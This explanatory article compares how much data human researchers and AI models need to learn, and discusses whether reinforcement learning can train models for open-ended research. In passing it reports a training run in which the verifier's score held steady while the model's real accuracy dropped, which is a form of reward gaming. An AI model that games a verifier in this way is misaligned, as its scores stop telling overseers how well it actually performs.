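# Data efficiency of human researchers and AI models, and reinforcement learning on open-ended research

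## What data efficiency and open-ended research mean

Data efficiency, which much of the literature calls sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are far more data-efficient than the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, at least on the simplest count. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a model trains on close to a million times as much text as a person encounters in childhood. Yet the same models write working software and solve graduate-level math problems, and the companies that build them hope to hand AI research over to them. Researchers spend much of their time on problems with little data and no known answers to check against. Informed people disagree sharply about how much models' low data efficiency matters for such problems.

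### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers start with random parameters and feed the network text cut into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The network predicts each next token, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The prediction error, called the loss, falls as training goes on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but hasn't been trained to answer questions, so it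 may well respond to a question with more questions.

To fine-tune a model on demonstrations, developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. This takes little compute or time. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a small run in which 313 training steps raised the share of tokens the model predicted correctly from 75.4% to 93.3%. Because the model learns by copying, it can match the person who wrote the demonstrations but cannot learn from them how to do better. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also warns that the model may reproduce the surface features of the examples and still generalise poorly.

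Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model makes several complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and a program called a verifier scores each one by checking whether it succeeded. In mathematics the verifier can compare the answer with a known one, and in programming it can run the code against a set of tests. Training then makes the better-scored attempts more likely. Fine-tuning usually comes first because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to score better than others. Verma's first run scored exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet produce an attempt worth grading, so the verifier had no better attempts to distinguish from worse ones. Where no program can judge the result, developers can use human ratings or a reward model trained to imitate a human judge.

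### Where the counting starts

Someone who has never programmed might learn Python from a course, practice programs and error messages. If we count from the beginning, the data also include everything that taught the learner to read, do arithmetic and follow instructions. When the same person learns JavaScript some years later, a short manual and a few small projects may be enough, because variables, loops and functions carry over and only the notation and some conventions are new.

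Total data efficiency concerns how much data a learner needs to learn everything from the start, while marginal data efficiency concerns how much more it needs to add one skill to the many it already has. A programmer can learn a second programming language from little data because they already learned from much more data in school and while learning their first language. For a language model, the total is all the pretraining data, including a huge amount of public code, and the marginal amount is the data it then needs to learn one more programming language.

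The distinction came up in an online discussion of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In *Is GPT-3 already sample-efficient?*, Kokotajlo had asked how often a fact must appear in the training text before the model learns it. He tried the names of people in a small online community and found that GPT-3 recognised many of them. A web search gave about ten thousand hits for a typical name. Since the training text included only part of the web, he made a rough guess, without access to the training data, that each name appeared in it perhaps a hundred or a thousand times. One reply proposed that GPT-3 was inefficient in total but very efficient at the margin, which would explain why people disagreed about its efficiency.

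Patel rejects the second half of that. He points out that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas a model needs something like that even after pretraining. His evidence is that companies hire lawyers, consultants and even specialists in formatting Word documents to write examples and grading criteria, by his account hundreds of people for each skill. This is an observation about an industry, and he does not measure how much a given model would learn from less. He also notes that a student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of attempts (rollouts) at a single task. Whether those attempts count as data is partly a matter of definition, since they require computation and a working verifier but nobody has to write them.

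*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the other side. Its central claim is that data efficiency has no clear meaning until one states the learner's prior, meaning what the learner assumes or knows before starting the task. The same network design can look very inefficient when it starts from random parameters and very efficient when it starts from a good base. In the essay's example, also from programming, a leading model can often use an unfamiliar software interface correctly after reading the documentation once.

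Patel's example and the essay's conflict less than they seem to, because Patel's is about training a model to professional competence, while the essay's is about a model that reads a manual and then does the job.

### Learning without training

Reading the manual is an example of in-context learning, which means learning from material in the prompt with no change to the model's parameters. It counts as a third kind of learning, beside training from scratch and fine-tuning. Training from scratch starts with random parameters, so the model has to learn every regularity from the data. Fine-tuning starts with a trained model and makes lasting changes to its parameters. In-context learning also starts with a trained model, but the model retains nothing from the manual once it is no longer in the prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues,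 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

They also ran a controlled comparison using small artificial languages, each with its own grammar, which they invented so that no model could have seen them in pretraining. They gave 18 openly available models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the same example strings by both routes, varying the number from 1 to 1,024. A model passed if it assigned higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones, some of which were only a few edits away from a correct string.

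On new strings from the language they had studied, the models generally did better with fine-tuning than with in-context learning. On a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if the new language was close to the old one. In-context learning varied considerably between models, with larger models doing better, and was sensitive to which symbols the language used. Fine-tuning had neither weakness. These are small models and toy grammars, so the result may not carry over to today's leading systems. But it does show that a model's data efficiency can differ between fine-tuning and in-context learning, even when the examples and the test stay the same.

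The open-book route also has practical limits. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting (2026)* notes that the prompt holds only so much material, that long prompts take up a lot of memory, and that the user pays for processing the examples at the time of use. Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the model. *When Thoughts Become Memory (2026)* collects the competing accounts, including that the model updates beliefs it formed in pretraining, that it runs a learning procedure it acquired there, and that it performs a kind of hidden fine-tuning on its temporary internal state. If the last account is right, the second and third kinds of learning differ more in where the change is stored than in how it comes about.

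### Checkable tasks and open-ended research

A task is checkable if a verifier can decide whether it was done successfully. The standard example is passing a set of software tests, but much of the work in AI research is also checkable. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list many cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. MLE-Bench enters models in 75 data-science competitions and scores them by the competitions' own metrics. In Autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, and a program measures whether each edit lowers the loss or saves computation.

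Such tasks can be hard. One is making a small language model train faster, at which agents have already beaten expert human results. A verifier's checks may not match what its author intended. In another of Verma's runs, for example, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy on the task dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Open-ended research has no method or test of success fixed in advance. Kirgis and colleagues list the parts of the work that an agent cannot accomplish by increasing a score: choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and recognising when an approach has failed and it should start again. This is usually called research judgement.

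Expert opinion is a poor replacement for a verifier here. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tested its reviewing by sending the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Research does differ in quality, but expert judgments of it are noisy, and each one takes an expert's time, whereas rerunning a software test takes almost no effort.

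### One project, taken apart

Most real projects contain both kinds of work, and one of the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied shows the division between them. It concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can go wrong without warning when the data they are used on no longer resemble the data they were given to work from, and the task was to design a detector for that change. A group at the University of Toronto had written a paper on the problem but not yet published it. Kirgis and colleagues gave the task to a research agent, which is a language model with tools and a control program that lets it run experiments by itself. They asked Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, to review what the agent produced.

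Much of the agent's work had a clear test of success. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and got them running. It also wrote code that regenerates the results in its paper, so anyone can run the code and compare the numbers. If the project had involved training a new model, a program could have checked whether the loss fell. The page limit was just as easy to check, but the agent wrote ten pages when the conference allows nine.

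The agent had computed six statistics from the internal workings of the table model, found that none of them gave an advantage, and concluded in its paper that looking inside the model does not help. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Six failures are weak evidence that no other statistic would help, so the conclusion would not follow even if every number in the paper were correct and every script ran without error. He also found that the work largely repeated earlier papers. No test of the code would reveal this unless somebody had first decided what counts as new.

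Before the agent started, the Toronto researchers had already decided that the question was worth asking. An evaluation of this kind therefore doesn't test the ability to make that judgement, which may be the hardest in research.

### What is in dispute

The oldest disagreement is about why the gap in data efficiency exists. Patel thinks people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way and that making current models bigger cannot close the gap. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of the gap to unequal comparisons, the brain's greater size, and differences in method that ordinary engineering might remove.

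Reinforcement learning needs a score, and nobody has a trustworthy one for research judgement. Training on mathematics and code may improve that judgement through transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that differ from those a model trained on, or it may leave it much as it was. Another approach is to build a reliable judge of research, which Kirgis and colleagues think could bring quick progress. The AI reviewers in their study pointed out many of the faults that the human experts found. But the human experts rejected both of the agents' papers, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good paper or would reject every paper.

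The most consequential dispute is over what this means for automating research. According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers fix data efficiency, which would require inefficient learners to discover how to learn efficiently. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to speed up narrow, checkable work such as making existing systems cheaper to run, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress. The outcome depends heavily on how much of AI development is open-ended and how much is steady improvement on already specified targets, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know.

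## The view that current models learn in a far less efficient way

People who think current models learn in a far less efficient way usually start by counting words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 210 million words by the age of 18, in line with his round figure of 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of a leading model at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Many companies keep the true amounts secret, and the ratio of model to human data depends heavily on which figure one picks. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the 18-year-old's total, while the millionfold gap Patel quotes requires 200 trillion.

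The human figure is uncertain too. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, took a million words a month as a rough upper limit on the speech a child hears. He added two or three books a week for much of the time after a person learns to read, and estimated a total of about 400 million words for a literate 20-year-old. For people who grow up hearing little speech and don't read, he estimated 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by the age of 20. GPT-3 had trained on about half a trillion tokens and Chinchilla, a research model, on about one trillion, so he put the gap between people and models at three to five orders of magnitude (a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold). Training sets have since grown at least tenfold, which has widened the gap.

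The table sets both estimates against present-day training sets, at three quarters of a word per token.

| Person | Tokens taken in | Ratio to 10 trillion | Ratio to 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literate 20-year-old, upper bound (Frank) | 530 million | 19,000 | 380,000 |
| 18-year-old (Patel's estimate) | 200 million | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 20-year-old, little speech and no reading (Frank) | 40 million | 250,000 | 5,000,000 |

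The bottom row matters most for the argument, because people who grow up with little language still learn to reason about new things. Frank gives the example of a child who learns the rules of an unfamiliar board game at school. The count leaves out evolution and everything people see and touch, but Patel argues that neither can account for the difference.

### What a researcher reads

Learning to do research adds little to the total amount of data a human learns from. Academics report reading about 20 articles a month. Tenopir, King and colleagues, in *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use*, found an average of 20.66 at five American universities in 2012, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Scientists Reading Less?* (2014) gives 22 for American scientists and social scientists in the same year. Price (2019), in *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles*, summarises a 2018 international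 survey that found almost 20.

Suppose someone reads at this rate for ten years, from the start of university to the end of a doctorate, and each article is 10,000 tokens long. They would read 240 articles a year and 24 million tokens over the decade, about an eighth of what Patel thinks the same person took in while growing up. This is only an illustration, since undergraduates probably read fewer articles than professors do, few people read every article to the end, and the total excludes textbooks, code and conversation. But even if we multiply the 24 million by ten to cover what it excludes, then add Patel's estimate for growing up, the researcher's lifetime total is 440 million tokens, and 10 trillion is still about 23,000 times as much.

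Much of what a young researcher learns also comes from working beside an experienced one. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel made this point to Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever's junior colleagues talk with him, look at his code and pick up his way of thinking, without anyone having to design a scored exercise for each thing they learn.

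### A better method of learning

A large ratio doesn't prove that people have a better learning method, since they may start with more built in. Sutskever grants that evolution may have built in much of what people need to see and move, abilities that mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them in the same way. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he reasons, the reason is probably better learning in general, not a complicated inborn prior.

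This reasoning has a gap, because evolution could have helped people learn to program without ever selecting for programming ability. People invented mathematics and programming languages to suit their own minds, and students come to them with abilities in language, counting and planning that may carry over.

Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is generalisation, or how well a learner copes with cases unlike those it practised on. He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Models are like the first student, only more so, because developers gather every problem they can find and then generate more. Sutskever thinks this may explain why a model can pass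 very hard tests but still go back and forth between two bugs. When a user asks it to fix the first, it can introduce a second, and then bring back the first while fixing the second.

Sutskever suggests that people also have a reliable sense of how well they are doing. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. Researchers call a running estimate of how well things are going a value function. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he doesn't think they are the whole answer, because training can achieve the same things without them, just more slowly. He says he has views on the missing principle but declines to discuss them, so outsiders cannot judge them. He also has a commercial interest,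 since his company has raised $3 billion and is pursuing its own approach. The Decoder (2025) reported that he later clarified his position, saying that scaling up current methods will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), arguing that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The design of the whole brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science and rockets. He guesses that a machine using the right method could train to human level on something like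 a single gaming graphics card. In a comment under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he says this guess rests mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and only partly on its data efficiency.

Neuroscientists don't know how the cortex works, so the cortex is better evidence that an efficient method is possible than that the method is simple. Byrnes acknowledges that people have failed to find the method despite decades of work and billions of dollars, but he answers that some mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight even though they took a great deal of work to find.

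In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern guesses that brains may learn efficiently because they have far more adjustable connections than their data seem to require and change them in very large, noisy steps. Such a learner would memorise little and perform poorly for most of its training, then settle on a solution that generalises very well. Gwern proposes building artificial networks that learn in the same way.

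### An experiment nobody has run

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes describes a test that could distinguish his view from its rivals. An experimenter would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's pretraining data, then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

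Byrnes bases this view on how a language model produces text. For each token, the model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers, and its parameters don't change between passes. Someone new to linear algebra who is learning it from textbooks has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks a single pass has too few steps for this. The model can write notes to itself, but he argues that on the next pass it will find the notes as unintelligible as the textbooks. A human student would need weeks or months with the same textbooks, and her brain would change as she read.

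A critic in the discussion replies that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly. The critic accepts that current models are bad at this and that the training might be very inefficient. The disagreement is testable, but the test would require training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered data.

It matters because many developers hope that models can keep learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, without any change to their parameters. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says that the field largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing the material in the prompt. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and reports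 that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expects the first versions of continual learning soon but thinks that reaching the human level may take another five to ten years.

### The price of one more skill

Patel argues that even a pretrained model needs hundreds of experts to teach it each new skill. This argument avoids most of the dispute about where to start counting the data that humans learn from. If the trillions of tokens in pretraining only made up for what evolution gives humans, a pretrained model should need about as little teaching as an educated adult to learn a new skill.

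Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of manufacturing data that works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so developers first buy demonstrations from experts. Firms such as Mercor and Surge recruit these experts, who also explain their reasoning and write rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer). He says this industry earns billions of dollars a year.

Patel had already made much of this argument in a December 2025 essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The essay quotes Beren Millidge, who compares the trade in demonstrations to earlier expert systems. Specialists helped to write their knowledge directly into those programs, whereas today they supply worked examples on which models are trained. Millidge takes the scale of the effort as a sign that models still lack the core of learning, and it has moved him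 slightly towards expecting human-level AI later.

The essay also describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem that one could easily train a model to solve. Patel agrees that one could, but the training would be specific to how one lab prepares its slides, and the biologist's job includes many such tasks. A human colleague learns each of them from a little explanation and practice, whereas building a training pipeline for every one would not be worthwhile.

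Patel also takes the companies' spending as evidence of what they expect. He argues that if models were about to learn on the job, there would be no point in training them to use web browsers and spreadsheets beforehand. This is weaker evidence than the macrophage story. A company that expected such a model in three years would still want to sell one that is good at spreadsheets this year, and Patel accepts that teaching a common skill once, for all users, can be worthwhile even when the teaching is inefficient.

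Direct evidence for the marginal claim is hard to find, and one commenter who discussed it online had seen no research behind it. The number of experts hired is a poor guide to how much teaching a model needs. A law firm can train a new associate on the filings it handles and let the associate ask about unusual ones. An AI developer wants a model that can handle every kind of filing for every customer, so it may hire a hundred lawyers for the variety of their cases when far fewer would be enough to teach the basics. Rubrics can also be used to test a model as well as train it. The artificial-language experiments by Ghosh and colleagues controlled the number of examples, but they compared ways of teaching models rather than comparing models with people. Measuring the marginal gap would require teaching an educated person and a trained model the same unfamiliar skill from the same materials,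 and recording how much each needed to reach the same score.

### Why open models catch up

Patel also cites how quickly competitors catch up as evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation, but they can't see its design or training settings. Patel reasons that if improvements to these hidden details drove most progress, catching up would be harder, so the main driver must be data.

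But distillation passes on a skill no matter how the first model acquired it. Suppose a company discovers a better learning method and its model gets better at writing proofs. A competitor that trains on thousands of those proofs will gain some of the skill without knowing the method. The speed with which competitors catch up is therefore poor evidence of how the leader got ahead.

Training methods can spread between companies, as data can. Patel himself suggested in his December essay that staff poaching, rumours and reverse engineering may keep any one company from holding a lead, and all three can spread methods. Followers also know which results are possible and can skip some of the leader's failed experiments. And if open developers tune their models to the tests used in the comparison, the true lag is longer than four months. Patel may still be right that better data account for most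 of the recent progress, but that would mean only that companies have improved their data faster than their learning methods. It would not show how far those methods fall short of human learning.

### Companies founded on this view

Investors have put large sums behind the idea that a much more efficient method exists. The startup Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models. It is considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters.

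The company's figure for learning new tasks is much lower. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026) reports co-founder Smith's view that models are thousands of times less efficient than people. The two figures are compatible if the larger one refers to total efficiency and the smaller one to marginal efficiency. Smith also says that a millionfold improvement would make it a million times easier to adapt AI to a particular industry. If his estimate for new tasks is right, a system with that improvement would need hundreds of times less data than a person.

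Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data and learn continuously from experience. Even a hundredfold saving would only reduce 10 trillion tokens to 100 billion, which is 500 times what Patel's 18-year-old has taken in. The company raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. As of May 2026, it was in early talks about another round at around $4 billion, according to Sacra's investment research profile *Core Automation*.

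Neither company appears to have published results that outsiders could use to check its estimates. NeuronFeed's directory entry *Flapping Airplanes* describes the lab as still keeping its research directions private. Core Automation had no product as of May, according to Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk*, but it was already using AI agents to read papers, set up experiments and debug code for its own research. It is thus trying a version of the plan that Patel finds implausible, in which today's inefficient models help discover one that learns efficiently.

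## The view that most of the gap comes from unequal comparisons

In *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche accepts that models usually appear to need enormously more data than people, but argues that most of the gap comes from comparing unlike learners. One of his examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. A person can become competitive at the game in well under a year. From the published details of AlphaStar's training, Knoche estimates that it imitated about 18 years of human play and then played against itself for 13,300 years. But the person already knew what armies, maps and supplies were, while AlphaStar started with random parameters.

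Knoche lists several such inequalities, and thinks their importance varies from one comparison to another. He doesn't add them up into a single figure.

### What a learner already knows

A learner with a good prior needs less data because it has fewer possibilities to rule out. If a learner considers a million rules equally likely, and each example eliminates half of those that remain, it needs about 20 examples to find the right one. If earlier experience has narrowed the choice to eight rules, it needs only three. Real learning is much messier, but Knoche thinks the same thing happens when a child hears the word "zebra" as someone points at a striped animal. The child has spent years learning to sort the world into animals, objects and actions, so they only have to attach the new word to a category they already have.

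Developers can give a network a little of this preparation with little extra training. Knoche describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a language model on patterns from simple grid simulations before showing it any text. Each pattern followed a different hidden rule, and the model had to infer the rule to predict what came next. After 160 million tokens of this, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from scratch. It also outperformed a model first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. The gain is useful but tiny compared with ratios in the thousands.

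Gwern also thinks that networks learn about as well as people or animals in many narrow comparisons that try to equalise the starting point, such as learning an unfamiliar language from a book. He is puzzled that they still need so much data in pretraining, and he finds none of the usual explanations satisfactory.

### What evolution could have supplied

One of those explanations treats evolution as humanity's pretraining. Patel objects that the genome is too small to store the results of that pretraining. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it can store at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, but the lower figure strengthens his argument. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if the genome described only the brain, it would have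 one bit for every 25,000 synapses, far too few to specify each synapse's strength.

Evolution could still have supplied a learning procedure and its goals, which take up much less space. The program that trains a large model is also tiny compared with the finished model, and Patel suspects that evolution found good settings and goals for learning. Genomes can produce specific skills too. Gwern points out that some prey animals walk within hours of birth, partly because they practise the movements in the womb, whereas a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling. If people start life with fewer finished skills than a calf, evolution probably helped them mainly by making them good at learning. This brings the two views closer, since Patel could call the same inheritance a better method of learning.

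Knoche doubts that the inheritance includes a better rule for adjusting connections. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which works backwards from each error to find how much each parameter contributed to it. The brain probably uses a different rule, because it seems to lack the machinery for backpropagation. Researchers have proposed many rules that a brain could plausibly follow, and none has yet beaten backpropagation on large networks. But the brain's actual rule is still unknown, so it could still be better.

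### Innate goals

In an interview with Patel in December 2025, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone conjectured that evolution's main contribution may have been the brain's loss functions, the goals that guide its learning. A language model in pretraining has a single goal, but Marblestone suggests that the brain has many, which serve different areas and switch on at different stages of development. Together they would form a curriculum that evolution refined over many generations. For instance, a baby with an innate interest in faces would get a lot of practice at reading expressions in an ordinary day.

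Knoche thinks curiosity is the innate drive with the best evidence behind it. In some video games, rewards are so rare that a program exploring at random may never reach one and so have nothing to learn from. Developers can add a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57, a program trained with such rewards, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set.

Gwern is less impressed by children's curiosity. He notes that they may watch the same video hundreds of times, and that they seem to explore a new game largely at random, less sensibly than an adult would. Knoche himself reports that curricula helped little in BabyLM, a competition for language models trained on roughly the amount of text a child encounters. This is only weak evidence against Marblestone, because the result is about the choice and order of training texts, while his idea is about goals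 that change as the learner develops.

Even if he is right, developers would still have to find the goals. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on Gwern's website, describes evolution as a slow outer process that needs a lot of data and trains a fast inner learner that needs little. Knoche similarly points out that natural selection shaped human drives over hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as a single attempt. Developers might rediscover something simple like curiosity by hand, but he expects reproducing the more intricate drives to take a lot of computation.

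### Sight, hearing and touch

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as much visual data as a large collection of training text contains. Knoche thinks LeCun assumed too high a rate, and redoes the calculation for a 12-year-old. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, rather than the 80 LeCun assumed. Because both eyes see much the same scene, Knoche adds only a fifth for the second eye. That gives 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 quadrillion bits over 200 million waking seconds. The largest training collection he lists for an open model has 40 trillion tokens of about 4 bits each, or 160 trillion bits. By this count, the child has taken in 15 times as much data as the collection contains.

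But much of what people see hardly changes from one minute to the next. Gwern gives the example of someone sitting in a room looking at a computer screen, and concludes that the raw rate of sensory data means very little. Knoche's calculation accounts for compression in the eye, but not for repetition over longer periods. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory data up to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits a token, Knoche's figure for sight alone is 600 trillion tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of at least several hundred, so the choice between them determines whether the child or the model is judged to have had more data.

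Patel and Byrnes both make an argument that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. They say that blind and deafblind people are as intelligent as anyone else, so the large amount of sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent. Byrnes adds that a fair count would also include the images that models train on. Neither cites a study. Gwern makes a more qualified claim, that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, often remains normal.

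The strength of the argument depends on how much data a blind child loses. Byrnes says, from memory, that sight provides more than 99% of all sensory data. Knoche thinks the other senses together might provide about as much as sight, in which case a blind child would lose only half. A person who is also deaf loses more on either estimate. Sight plainly isn't necessary for general intelligence, so Knoche's factor of 15, which comes entirely from sight, explains rather little of the gap.

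### Practice in the imagination

Someone can picture a wardrobe jamming in a doorway before moving it. The picture comes from a world model, an internal model of how things behave, and a learner that has one can practise inside it. Knoche thinks the brain probably learns this way. When developers train language models with reinforcement learning, the models learn nearly everything from attempts they actually carry out. Some game-playing programs that practise inside a learned world model need far less real play, and Knoche expects language models to need less data once developers work out how to let them practise this way too.

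Byrnes replies that imagined experience still counts when comparing people with machines. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learned. A person playing chess in her head takes in little from her surroundings, so imagined practice takes time away from real experience. At ten minutes a game, 40 million imagined games would take about 760 years. Another commenter suggested that people may run such simulations unconsciously and much faster, but Byrnes doesn't find this plausible.

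Imagined practice saves data for a developer who is short of real data, whether or not people learn this way. But it explains human efficiency only if people run the fast unconscious simulations that Byrnes rejects, or if their world model is so good that a little imagined practice teaches them a lot.

### The size of the brain

The brain is also very large. Knoche estimates that it has 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, though he admits that nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same loss. He argues that this favoured the evolution of large brains, because a lifetime limits how much an animal can experience, whereas a bigger brain mainly needs more energy. AI companies have had plenty of text and limited computation, so they have trained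 smaller networks on far more data.

Patel answers that, under a standard scaling law, even making the network infinitely large would cut the data it needs by only about ten times. Gwern thinks such laws may not apply to networks trained in a very different way. He proposes training in large, noisy steps, an idea he dates to April 2024. The network would have perhaps 100 trillion parameters and learn from only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible. Training would alternate between large steps, which help the network escape a memorised solution, and small steps, which let it settle afterwards.

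Researchers have seen a similar effect on toy problems. A small network first memorises the sums it trains on and gets almost every new one wrong. Much later in training, it can start getting new ones right because it has found a general method. Gwern suggests trying his idea on arithmetic first and looking only at the hardest problems, since a network that is finding the general method may do worse on average than an ordinary one. He calls the proposal speculative and says there is essentially no research on training language models with more than 10 trillion parameters.

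### Learning to drive

Most of these factors apply to learning to drive. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and Knoche and Byrnes use 30. By age 16, a teenager has been awake for about 93,000 hours, at 16 hours a day. When Knoche wrote, Waymo's cars had driven themselves about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with its supervised driving system. The table converts these distances into hours, assuming an average of 30 miles an hour.

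| Company | Hours driven | Ratio to 30 hours of practice | Ratio to 93,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 220,000 | 70 |
| Tesla | 330 million | 11 million | 3,600 |

Counting the teenager's earlier life reduces each ratio about 3,000-fold. Tesla's remaining ratio fits Patel's estimate that the companies still needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. These figures are rough because a company doesn't necessarily train on every mile its cars drive, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

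Knoche attributes much of the remainder to the car's computer, which has to hold the finished network in limited memory. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters if each takes four bits and nothing else needs the space. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses. A network this small needs more data to reach a given standard, and Knoche suspects that it can't reach some levels of reliability however many miles it trains on. A lack of simulated practice can't be the reason, because both companies already train their systems inside learned simulations of traffic.

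Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data. But he argues that no known general method could learn to drive as well as a person even if it had experience equivalent to the teenager's, with 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he says, somebody would have done it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He anticipates and rejects the replies that the network would be too big for a car or the computation too expensive.

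Knoche concedes that some ideas are missing, especially for learning while acting and for navigating. He still gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's on-board computer. Two years of driving around the clock is 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the teenager's practice but less than a fifth of her waking life until then.

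He also repeats that the network might be too big for a car. That doesn't fully answer Byrnes, since a demonstration could use a simulated car, with the network running in a data centre. Cost is a better answer, because Knoche expects the missing ideas to require more computation as well.

### Paying for data efficiency with computation

Knoche concludes that developers can improve data efficiency a good deal, but mostly by using more computation. A bigger network needs more computation for every token, and a learner that practises in situations simulated by its world model has to run that model repeatedly. He also cites Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write new documents on the themes of existing ones. Adding these to the training text achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought, but training and running the extra model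 took additional computation. The grid patterns saved both data and computation, but he expects methods that save both to become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones.

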